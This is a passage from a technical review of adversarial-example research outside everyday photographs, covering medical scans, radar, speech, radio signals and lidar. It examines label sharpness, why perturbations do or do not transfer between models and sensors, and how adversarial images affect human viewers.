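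Changing the labels while keeping the images would be a better test, and Konz and Mazurowski already have a suitable pair of tasks. On the same brain CT scans, detecting any haemorrhage had a label sharpness of 0.00021, compared with 0.000145 for detecting one particular type. All six networks were more accurate on the less sharp task, although two had a higher loss on it. Attacking these networks would show whether robustness also changes with label sharpness when the scanner and the anatomy stay the same.

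### Skin lesions and relabelled scans

Konz and Mazurowski also tested a third domain, photographs of skin lesions, which are in colour like everyday images but taken in a standard way for clinical use like radiology scans. The lesion photographs had a label sharpness of about 0.0001, at the upper end of the everyday datasets and below all the radiology ones. Networks trained on them should therefore be slightly more fragile than everyday-image networks and less fragile than radiology networks. Some architectures did fall between the two groups, while others were about as robust as the everyday-image networks. The result fits the theory, but it adds only one dataset.

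Medical images also provide evidence about the mechanism. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five kinds of medical image. They trained networks on perturbed and relabelled images, then tested them on clean ones. Balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) was 59.24% on tissue slides with nine classes, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with two classes, compared with 50%.

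The result from Mouton and colleagues suggests that non-robust features help predict the label in medical images as well as in photographs. But they used random wrong labels, so the leakage of robust features that Goh found may explain part of the result.

Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to about zero on all five datasets, while adversarially trained ones kept 57% to 74%. Because every ordinary network failed at this budget, we can't tell from these figures which kind of image is more vulnerable, so they neither support nor contradict label sharpness.

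The non-robust features also failed under ordinary image damage such as blur and noise. On damaged retinal scans, an ordinary network had a balanced accuracy of 27.72%, while an adversarially trained one had 60.90%. On clean scans, the ordinary network did better, with 82.90% compared to 72.60%.

### What label sharpness predicts for MSTAR

MSTAR should have high label sharpness, because two types of tank seen from the same side can look alike on radar. If label sharpness determines how easily a classifier is fooled, MSTAR classifiers should be easier to fool than photograph classifiers of the same design, for the same reason that radiology classifiers are. Nobody appears to have published a label sharpness value for SAR images, and Konz and Mazurowski list satellite imaging among the domains still to study. For data with more than two classes, such as MSTAR's ten vehicles, they suggest setting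 the numerator in the label sharpness formula to 1 whenever two labels differ.

Speckle makes such a value hard to interpret, because it makes any two radar images differ even when the vehicles are identical. On a logarithmic scale that spans 40 dB, speckle has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Two 128 × 128-pixel images with independent speckle would then be about 0.14 × √2 × 128, or 25, apart, so K could hardly exceed 0.04. On a linear scale, speckle in grass 40 dB below the brightest point separates the images by only about 0.9, so K could be as high as 1.1.

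The choice of pixel scale could therefore change K by far more than the 2.5-fold difference between radiology and everyday images. A low K caused by speckle might also make a radar classifier seem robust when it is not.

Comparing pairs of vehicles within MSTAR would avoid much of this problem. Its ten vehicles make 45 pairs, all imaged by the same radar with similar speckle. Researchers could calculate K for each pair, train a two-class network on it and measure the network's robustness. Many pairs share a vehicle, so they would not count as 45 independent datasets, but a difference between sensors could not explain a clear relation between K and robustness. If pairs of photograph classes then fell on the same curve, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

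### Speech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns recordings into text. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten wrong sentences at random. For each sentence, they searched for a faint sound that, when added to the recording, would make DeepSpeech transcribe exactly that sentence, and they succeeded every time. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 dB below the peak of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude. For an image whose brightest pixel is 255, the same fraction would be about 7 grey levels, close to the usual limit on changes to photographs.

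FGSM, the one-step attack, could not make the network transcribe recordings as the chosen sentences. As Carlini and Wagner moved a recording in the FGSM direction, the loss fell at first, then levelled off long before the transcription matched. They attributed this to non-linearity in the step that converts sound into frequencies and in the network's recurrent layers, which process a recording piece by piece and carry information forward. They took this as preliminary evidence that linearity does not hold for audio. If so, Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation could not explain adversarial examples in every domain.

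Making a speech network transcribe a chosen sentence exactly is much harder than producing any wrong label, which is all that FGSM usually has to do on photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM works on speech only when any wrong transcription counts, and even then slower attacks need less distortion. Their result shows that the linear approximation breaks down over the distance a targeted attack needs, but not that speech networks are fragile for a different reason.

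Random noise too faint to change how DeepSpeech transcribes an ordinary recording can stop it from transcribing a targeted adversarial recording as the attacker's chosen sentence. A likely reason is that the attack searches for the faintest change that produces the sentence, so a small further change can undo it. Carlini and Wagner could make an attack survive noise at −30 dB, but the sound they added to the recording then had to be about 10 dB louder.

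Newer speech networks are vulnerable too. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried to make attacks played from a loudspeaker to a microphone harder to hear, because earlier ones were still audible. Doing so tended to make the attacks more reliable, but greatly increased the computation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that recordings altered to fool the small version of Whisper, another speech recogniser, caused a word error rate of 52.96% in the large version.

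### Radio signals

Radio classifiers allow a cleaner comparison between adversarial changes and random noise, because engineers routinely measure the power of both. Much of this work studies classifiers that identify the modulation of a short stretch of signal, meaning the way the transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information. No person looks at the signal, so researchers need another definition of a small change. Some require that the change be no more powerful than the background noise, and others require that the intended receiver can still decode the message.

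Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a convolutional network that distinguishes 11 modulations. With perturbations about as strong as the background noise, they could make it misclassify every signal. Adding a single fixed pattern with a tenth of the signal's power halved the network's accuracy, while random noise of the same power reduced it much less.

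In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) compared their fixed pattern with random noise of equal strength and with a stricter control, the same pattern with its values shuffled into a random order. Shuffling keeps every value and the total power but destroys the arrangement. Both controls had little effect, while the original pattern greatly reduced accuracy. Signals carrying the original pattern also tended to be classified as one of a few modulations, much as photographs carrying a fixed pattern tend to be given one of a few labels.

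The same contrast appears in a task with much finer distinctions. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise ten small transmitters by slight imperfections in their hardware. A PGD attack with a thousandth of the signal's power reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while white noise of equal power hardly changed it. All ten devices send the same opening sequence, so the classes differ only faintly and label sharpness should be high. Measuring K here would extend the comparison beyond images.

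Ma and colleagues' results also weaken part of Carlini and Wagner's explanation for why FGSM failed to produce chosen sentences on speech. FGSM fooled two kinds of recurrent network on nearly every signal, using a perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, so recurrent layers alone do not stop a one-step attack. However, this attack only had to cause a wrong answer, and it directly changed the frequency picture that the network receives, so the gradient did not have to pass through the conversion from a waveform. Either difference could explain the failure on speech.

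Modulation is also useful for studying causes because the best possible classifier is known when the noise follows a known distribution. Many digital modulations represent each symbol as one of a fixed set of points in a plane. The most efficient way to make a signal resemble another modulation is to move each symbol towards the nearest point of that modulation. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) compared these ideal shifts with the changes that fool networks.

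The attack moved the symbols in seemingly random directions when the network was ordinary, but further towards the correct points when it was adversarially trained. The ordinary network had apparently learned patterns that the best classifier does not need, so its weakness came from training rather than from the task. Ilyas and colleagues argue something similar about photographs, although Maroto and colleagues illustrate the point with only two signals.

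The task itself seems to limit robustness for one pair of modulations, QAM16 and QAM64. QAM16 uses 16 points, and QAM64 uses 64 points packed more tightly. After adversarial training with perturbations of 1% of the signal's power, the network could no longer tell them apart. If both have the same average power, moving every QAM16 symbol halfway to the nearest QAM64 point takes almost exactly 1% of that power. This calculation supports Maroto and colleagues, who suspected that such changes alter the true class. Some of the network's errors on this pair are therefore not adversarial examples. Label sharpness would predict such errors between two classes this close together.

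The problem persists in recent networks. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) found that transformers trained to recognise modulations are also vulnerable. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (November 2026) proposes defences against white-box attacks.

### Lidar

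Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. One of its best-known weaknesses has a cause specific to the sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that an attacker could use a laser to add about 60 false points and make a self-driving system detect a car just ahead, even though a real car at that distance returns around 2,000 points.

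Sun, Cao and colleagues suspected that the networks ignored occlusion, the blocking of laser pulses by objects in the way. A car that is far away or behind another car returns few points, so a network has to learn to recognise cars from sparse data. But a nearby car with nothing in front of it must return many points. To test whether networks accounted for this, the researchers moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. Three different detectors still reported a car every time, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. Moving the points of 100 distant cars closer gave a similar result.

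Attacks based on this flaw succeeded about 80% of the time. Checking detections for impossible gaps reduced the rate to 5.5%, and redesigning the network to use the view from the sensor reduced it to 2.3%. Adding attacked examples to the training data helped much less, lowering the attack success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another. A remedy aimed at occlusion stopped nearly all the successful attacks, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between datasets.

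The weakness is more like MSTAR networks' reliance on clutter than like sensitivity to faint perturbations. The networks learned a rule that works on ordinary data but fails when an attacker changes the usual physical conditions. The attack also adds a whole object to the scene and has no norm bound, so it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

Lidar networks have ordinary adversarial examples too. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes attacks that shift, add or remove selected points in an existing point cloud. The arrangement of the points can matter, as it does in radio. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), none of 100 random patterns of false points made the Apollo driving system detect an obstacle. But Sun, Cao and colleagues found that unoptimised patterns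 could fool a later version.

A flaw specific to one sensor can therefore exist alongside a more general weakness. Attacking the redesigned network by slightly shifting real points would help separate the two. If the network failed as easily as the older detectors, ignoring occlusion would explain the false cars but not the sensitivity to small changes.

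## Whether perturbations transfer between models, domains and sensors

If a perturbation made to fool a photograph classifier also fooled a radar classifier, the two networks would probably be responding to some of the same patterns. A failure to transfer would not show that the causes are separate, because two networks can be fragile for the same reason and still be vulnerable to different perturbations.

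### Fragility without transfer

An attack can fail to transfer between two models even when Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains why both are vulnerable. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each have 16,384 inputs and weights of size 0.01, and the signs of A's weights are unrelated to those of B's. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, choosing the signs to shift A's score as far as possible, A's score shifts by 1.64. The same changes typically shift B's score by only about 0.013, because their signs are unrelated to those of B's weights. B is just as fragile as A, since changes chosen for B would shift its score by 1.64.

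How much carries over depends on the angle θ between the two weight vectors. If the vectors have equal length and the attacker moves the image directly along A's weights, then

(shift in B's score) / (shift in A's score) = cos θ.

For unrelated vectors in n dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size. With 16,384 inputs this is 1/128, or about 0.008, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

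A modest overlap can be enough for an attack to transfer. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 in B. The attack made on A then changes B's prediction if cos θ is above 0.2/1.64, or about 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 83° between the vectors. If most images have a similar lead, a small increase in overlap can raise the transfer rate from near 0% to near 100%. Doubling the perturbation budget halves the overlap required.

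A transfer rate depends on the perturbation budget and on how fragile the target network is, as well as on what the two networks share. A large enough perturbation in any direction will also fool a network. To rule this out, researchers need a control such as random noise of equal energy, or the same pattern with its values shuffled, which Sandler and colleagues used on radio signals.

Transfer that clearly exceeds such a control shows that two networks have learned overlapping patterns. It doesn't show why either network is sensitive to those patterns, because shared non-robust features and shared interference patterns would both produce this transfer.

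### Attacks on pixels and on activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved that an attack can fail to transfer even between two networks that give identical outputs for every input. The first network in their proof turns an input x into H internal activations, φ(x), and computes a score from them:

f(x) = w·φ(x).

The second uses the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its score is

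(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x),

so the two networks always agree. If an attacker changes the input, both scores change by the same amount and the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the activations. The first score changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. For example, if w is (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90°, adding δ = (−1, 0) lowers the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

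For a random rotation or reflection Q, the strongest attack on the first network's activations does a fraction R of the same damage to the second. R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It averages zero and has a variance of 1/H, so half the time the attack moves the second score in the wrong direction. The chance of substantial transfer is at most

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With 512 activations, the number in the final layer of a ResNet-18, the chance that R reaches 0.2 in absolute value is below 1 in 13,000.

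Gupta and colleagues then tested ten ResNet-18 networks that classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation, applied either to the pixels or to the activations of a particular layer, that would make networks assign all 20 to another chosen class. The pixel attacks worked almost as well on new networks as on the attacked ones. The activation attacks hardly transferred, apart from occasional partial success at the first layer, where the networks' activations may not yet have diverged much. Optimising against up to seven networks at once made no apparent difference.

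The pixel attacks used very large budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget lets every pixel change by 64 grey levels, eight times the usual limit. Such a perturbation could add visible features of the new class to the image, and most networks would respond to those. The experiment supports the distinction between pixels and activations but gives little information about whether faint changes transfer.

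In the proof, pixel attacks transfer between the two networks because both receive the same input. A camera and a radar produce different inputs even when they observe the same vehicle, and changing one radar pixel corresponds to no particular change in a photograph. The two sensors' classifiers could therefore use equivalent internal rules and be equally vulnerable even if no pixel pattern fools both.

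### Between networks trained for one task

Perturbations transfer most easily between networks that learned the same task from the same images, but the rates vary widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attack methods on the same 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, making the perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and testing them on other networks. The table gives results for four of the methods.

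| Attack method | ResNet-50, attacked directly (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Iterated, with variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

Iterating FGSM doubles its success on the attacked network, but the resulting perturbations transfer less well. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation to details of that network's loss that other networks don't share. Variance tuning corrects each step using gradients from nearby images, which should favour directions that depend less on those details.

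The success rate on Inception-v3 ranges from 17.7% to 81.9% depending on the attack method, even though the two networks stay the same. A low rate from one method is therefore weak evidence that two networks have little in common.

These rates also include mistakes the victim network would make without an attack, since Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an attacked image. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison got about 40% of the images wrong under FGSM, iterated FGSM and several stronger methods. Because the choice of method made so little difference, most of those errors are probably ones the network would have made anyway.

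Transfer rates were much lower in semantic change detection, a remote-sensing task in which a network compares two overhead images of the same place and labels what has changed. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six networks on four optical datasets. They used PGD with a budget of 2/255 and measured success as the percentage fall in the F-score, which penalises both missed and false changes. The average fall was 88.11% when they attacked a network directly and 4.43% when they tested the same perturbations on the other five.

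Typical transferred attacks did little more damage than shifting each image at random by at most one pixel in each direction, which lowered the networks' F-scores by 1.4% to 3.2%.

Perturbations transferred best between CPGNet and BGSNet, which use the same type of encoder (the part of the network that extracts features), at 26.59% in one direction and 12.76% in the other. Two networks with related state-space encoders, a newer alternative to transformers, came next at 10% to 12%. Perturbations made for either of the two convolutional networks barely affected the other. Yu and colleagues note that the networks differ in many other ways, so the encoder may not be the cause. They used only plain PGD, and a method designed for transfer would probably have transferred better.

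Radar networks seem to have more weaknesses in common than optical networks, since *SAIPAS* describes digital adversarial examples as more transferable in radar than in optical imaging. But the uniformity of MSTAR images could make networks trained on them similar, regardless of why they are fragile.

### Between speech recognisers

Speech systems provide the clearest case of shared fragility without transfer. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found that gradient-based attacks almost always failed on any system other than the one attacked. They failed even between two copies trained separately with the same architecture, data split, settings and initial random seeds. It is implausible that two such copies are fragile for different reasons, so a failure to transfer between a camera and a radar would be little evidence about whether they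 share a cause.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in another review titled *SoK*, dispute the general finding. They made adversarial recordings on DeepSpeech that also worked on commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's, without knowing how those systems worked or what data they were trained on. They attribute earlier failures to weak traces of the target phrase in the altered recordings rather than to anything inherent in speech recognition. If so, recordings with stronger traces should transfer better, though people would also be more likely to hear the phrase.

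The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Making a model transcribe a chosen phrase is much harder than making it transcribe speech incorrectly, and recordings made to fool the small version of Whisper did cause many errors in the large one. Faint random noise could also stop Carlini and Wagner's targeted recordings from working, so small differences between two trained copies of a model could plausibly have the same effect.

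### Paintings, X-rays and borrowed weights

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) makes the best-known claim of transfer between image domains. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator, a network that adds a perturbation to any image it receives, on paintings, comics or chest X-rays. The perturbed images fooled ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 grey levels.

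The training procedure makes this less surprising. The generator was trained to fool a fixed classifier, and in the experiments with rates near 99%, that classifier had been trained on ImageNet. The paintings were only the images to perturb. One generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 99.58% of ImageNet photographs and the very similar VGG-19 on 98.97%, but the less similar ResNet-152 on only 47.90%. These results show transfer between ImageNet classifiers by a generator trained on paintings.

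Naseer and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they trained the generator to fool ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table shows how often the resulting perturbations changed an ImageNet classifier's prediction under the same limit of 10 grey levels.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
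| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47 | 33.69 | 31.81 |

When both the images and the classifier were medical, the generator beat random noise by about 17 percentage points on VGG-19 but by less than 4 on the other two networks. DenseNet-121 has the same architecture as ChexNet, so sharing an architecture gave little advantage. The paper's headline rate of about 88% for the X-ray generator on VGG-16-style networks allowed changes of up to 32 grey levels, at which random noise alone changed VGG-19's answer 61% of the time.

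Even the small excess over noise may not be evidence of transfer between separately trained networks. ChexNet's training started from ImageNet weights, so the network probably kept some filters that ImageNet classifiers also have. Repeating the test with an X-ray network trained from random weights would show how much of the effect those filters explain.

Pretrained weights can carry a weakness into a new domain. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) made perturbations using only ImageNet photographs and public networks trained on ImageNet. Their strongest attack selected 12 neurons with closely related activity and pushed them all far above their usual levels. They then added the perturbations to aerial photographs and tested classifiers made by retraining only the last one to three layers of the same public networks.

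The attacker needed no aerial images and no knowledge of the classes. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack lowered average accuracy by 76 percentage points on one aerial dataset and 80 on the other. On the first dataset, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.48% to 14.35%.

The perturbations were less effective against classifiers built from a different public network, where they lowered accuracy on the first dataset by 21 to 60 points. That is still a large effect, but all the public networks had been trained on ImageNet, so they probably responded to many of the same patterns.

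Bai and colleagues kept most of the pretrained layers fixed, which should make perturbations transfer more easily. Radar researchers who start from ImageNet weights often retrain more of the network, which may remove some of the inherited weakness. Bai and colleagues tested only optical images, so the size of that effect on radar is unknown.

### Between sensors

Most of the evidence on transfer across sensors comes from infrared cameras, but much of it concerns transfer between models that use the same kind of image. *AirflowAttack* (2026) perturbed thermal images with patterns that resemble moving warm air. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time on the model used to design it, and 50.6% and 51.7% of the time on two other models specialised in remote sensing. The paper suggests that models trained on infrared images learn similar representations of heat.

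*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) made one perturbation per detector on one infrared dataset and reused it on other datasets. On the hardest dataset, success rates ranged from 17.52% for RetinaNet to 76.15% for Mask R-CNN. The perturbations must exploit something more general than the backgrounds of the original images, but how general depends strongly on the detector.

Infrared models may also inherit weaknesses from the photograph models they were adapted from. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that describe infrared images in words, all of which started from weights learned on ordinary images. The researchers froze the main network and trained small added parts on infrared pictures synthesised from photographs. If a perturbation worked on both the original and adapted versions, that would reflect their shared weights more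 than any similarity between visible and infrared images.

Attacks on systems that recognise the same person in images from different cameras come closer to a cross-sensor test. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, compared three attacks designed on visible-light models. The attacks lowered average matching precision by 22% to 48% when other models matched altered visible images to visible ones, but by only 10% to 16% when models matched them to near-infrared images.

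Bian and colleagues explain that visible-light models rely on the colour of clothes, while models that match across sensors have to ignore it. An attack on colour therefore has little to exploit in the cross-sensor models. When they also designed their attack to disrupt the features that a near-infrared network extracts from visible images, the loss on visible-to-infrared matching rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. This fits the view that perturbations transfer to the extent that networks use the same patterns. However, this test altered only visible images, and the two matching tasks used different datasets.

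Other attacks affect both sensors because researchers designed them to. Bian and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses gradients from visible and near-infrared images to add one fixed pattern to both. They object that it ignores differences in how the images form, but it reduced precision by 30.1% for altered visible images and 51.0% for altered near-infrared ones, slightly more than their own attack. Near-infrared images have more in common with photographs than thermal or radar images do, because near-infrared cameras, like ordinary ones, record reflected light and so capture similar outlines and shading.

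Two attacks from 2026 on detectors that combine visible and infrared images are also poor evidence of transfer between sensors:

- *MEC-Patch* (2026) designs a physical patch from the emissivity of its materials, meaning how readily they radiate heat, so that it disrupts both images.
- *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) exploits the detectors' assumption that objects line up in the two images. A patch made on one detector succeeded 90.61% of the time on a second and 59.26% on a third, but a detector with a single sensor makes no such assumption.

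No published study appears to have tested perturbations made on a photograph classifier against a SAR classifier. A simple experiment would be to compute a fixed perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet-50, convert it to greyscale, and add it to MSTAR images. Researchers would then test these images on three ResNet-50 radar classifiers: one with most of its ImageNet layers frozen, one with every layer retrained from ImageNet weights, and one trained from random weights. A shuffled copy of the perturbation would serve as the control.

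If only the networks with ImageNet weights failed, their vulnerability would have come from those weights. If the network trained from random weights also failed much more often under the original pattern than under the shuffled one, radar and optical training would have made networks sensitive to some of the same patterns.

Most accounts of a shared cause predict that the perturbations would fail to transfer to that third network. The linear argument requires both networks to have steep gradients, but those gradients need not align. Non-robust features learned from radar echoes should differ from those learned from photographs, and overlaps between stored features should depend on which features the data contain. A failure to transfer would therefore be evidence against a common set of patterns, but hardly any evidence against a common mechanism.

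### Effects on people

Human vision is an unusual test of transfer because people share neither weights nor a training procedure with a neural network. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled a group of ten image networks. They showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, but the same perturbations had much less effect when turned upside down. The direction of the change therefore mattered for people as well, although changes of up to 32 grey levels were visible on closer inspection.

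Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two copies of the same picture, each altered to make networks assign it a different class, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 grey levels. Because viewers had to choose one copy, the test could detect a bias too slight to change what a person would call the picture.

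These effects are small compared with those on networks, but they suggest that some adversarial patterns are faint versions of features people also use to recognise objects. Springer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from networks alone. A radar version of the experiment would need trained analysts as viewers. If their judgements also shifted towards the class a perturbation targeted, the perturbation would contain some real evidence about vehicles, not just a quirk of the clutter in MSTAR.
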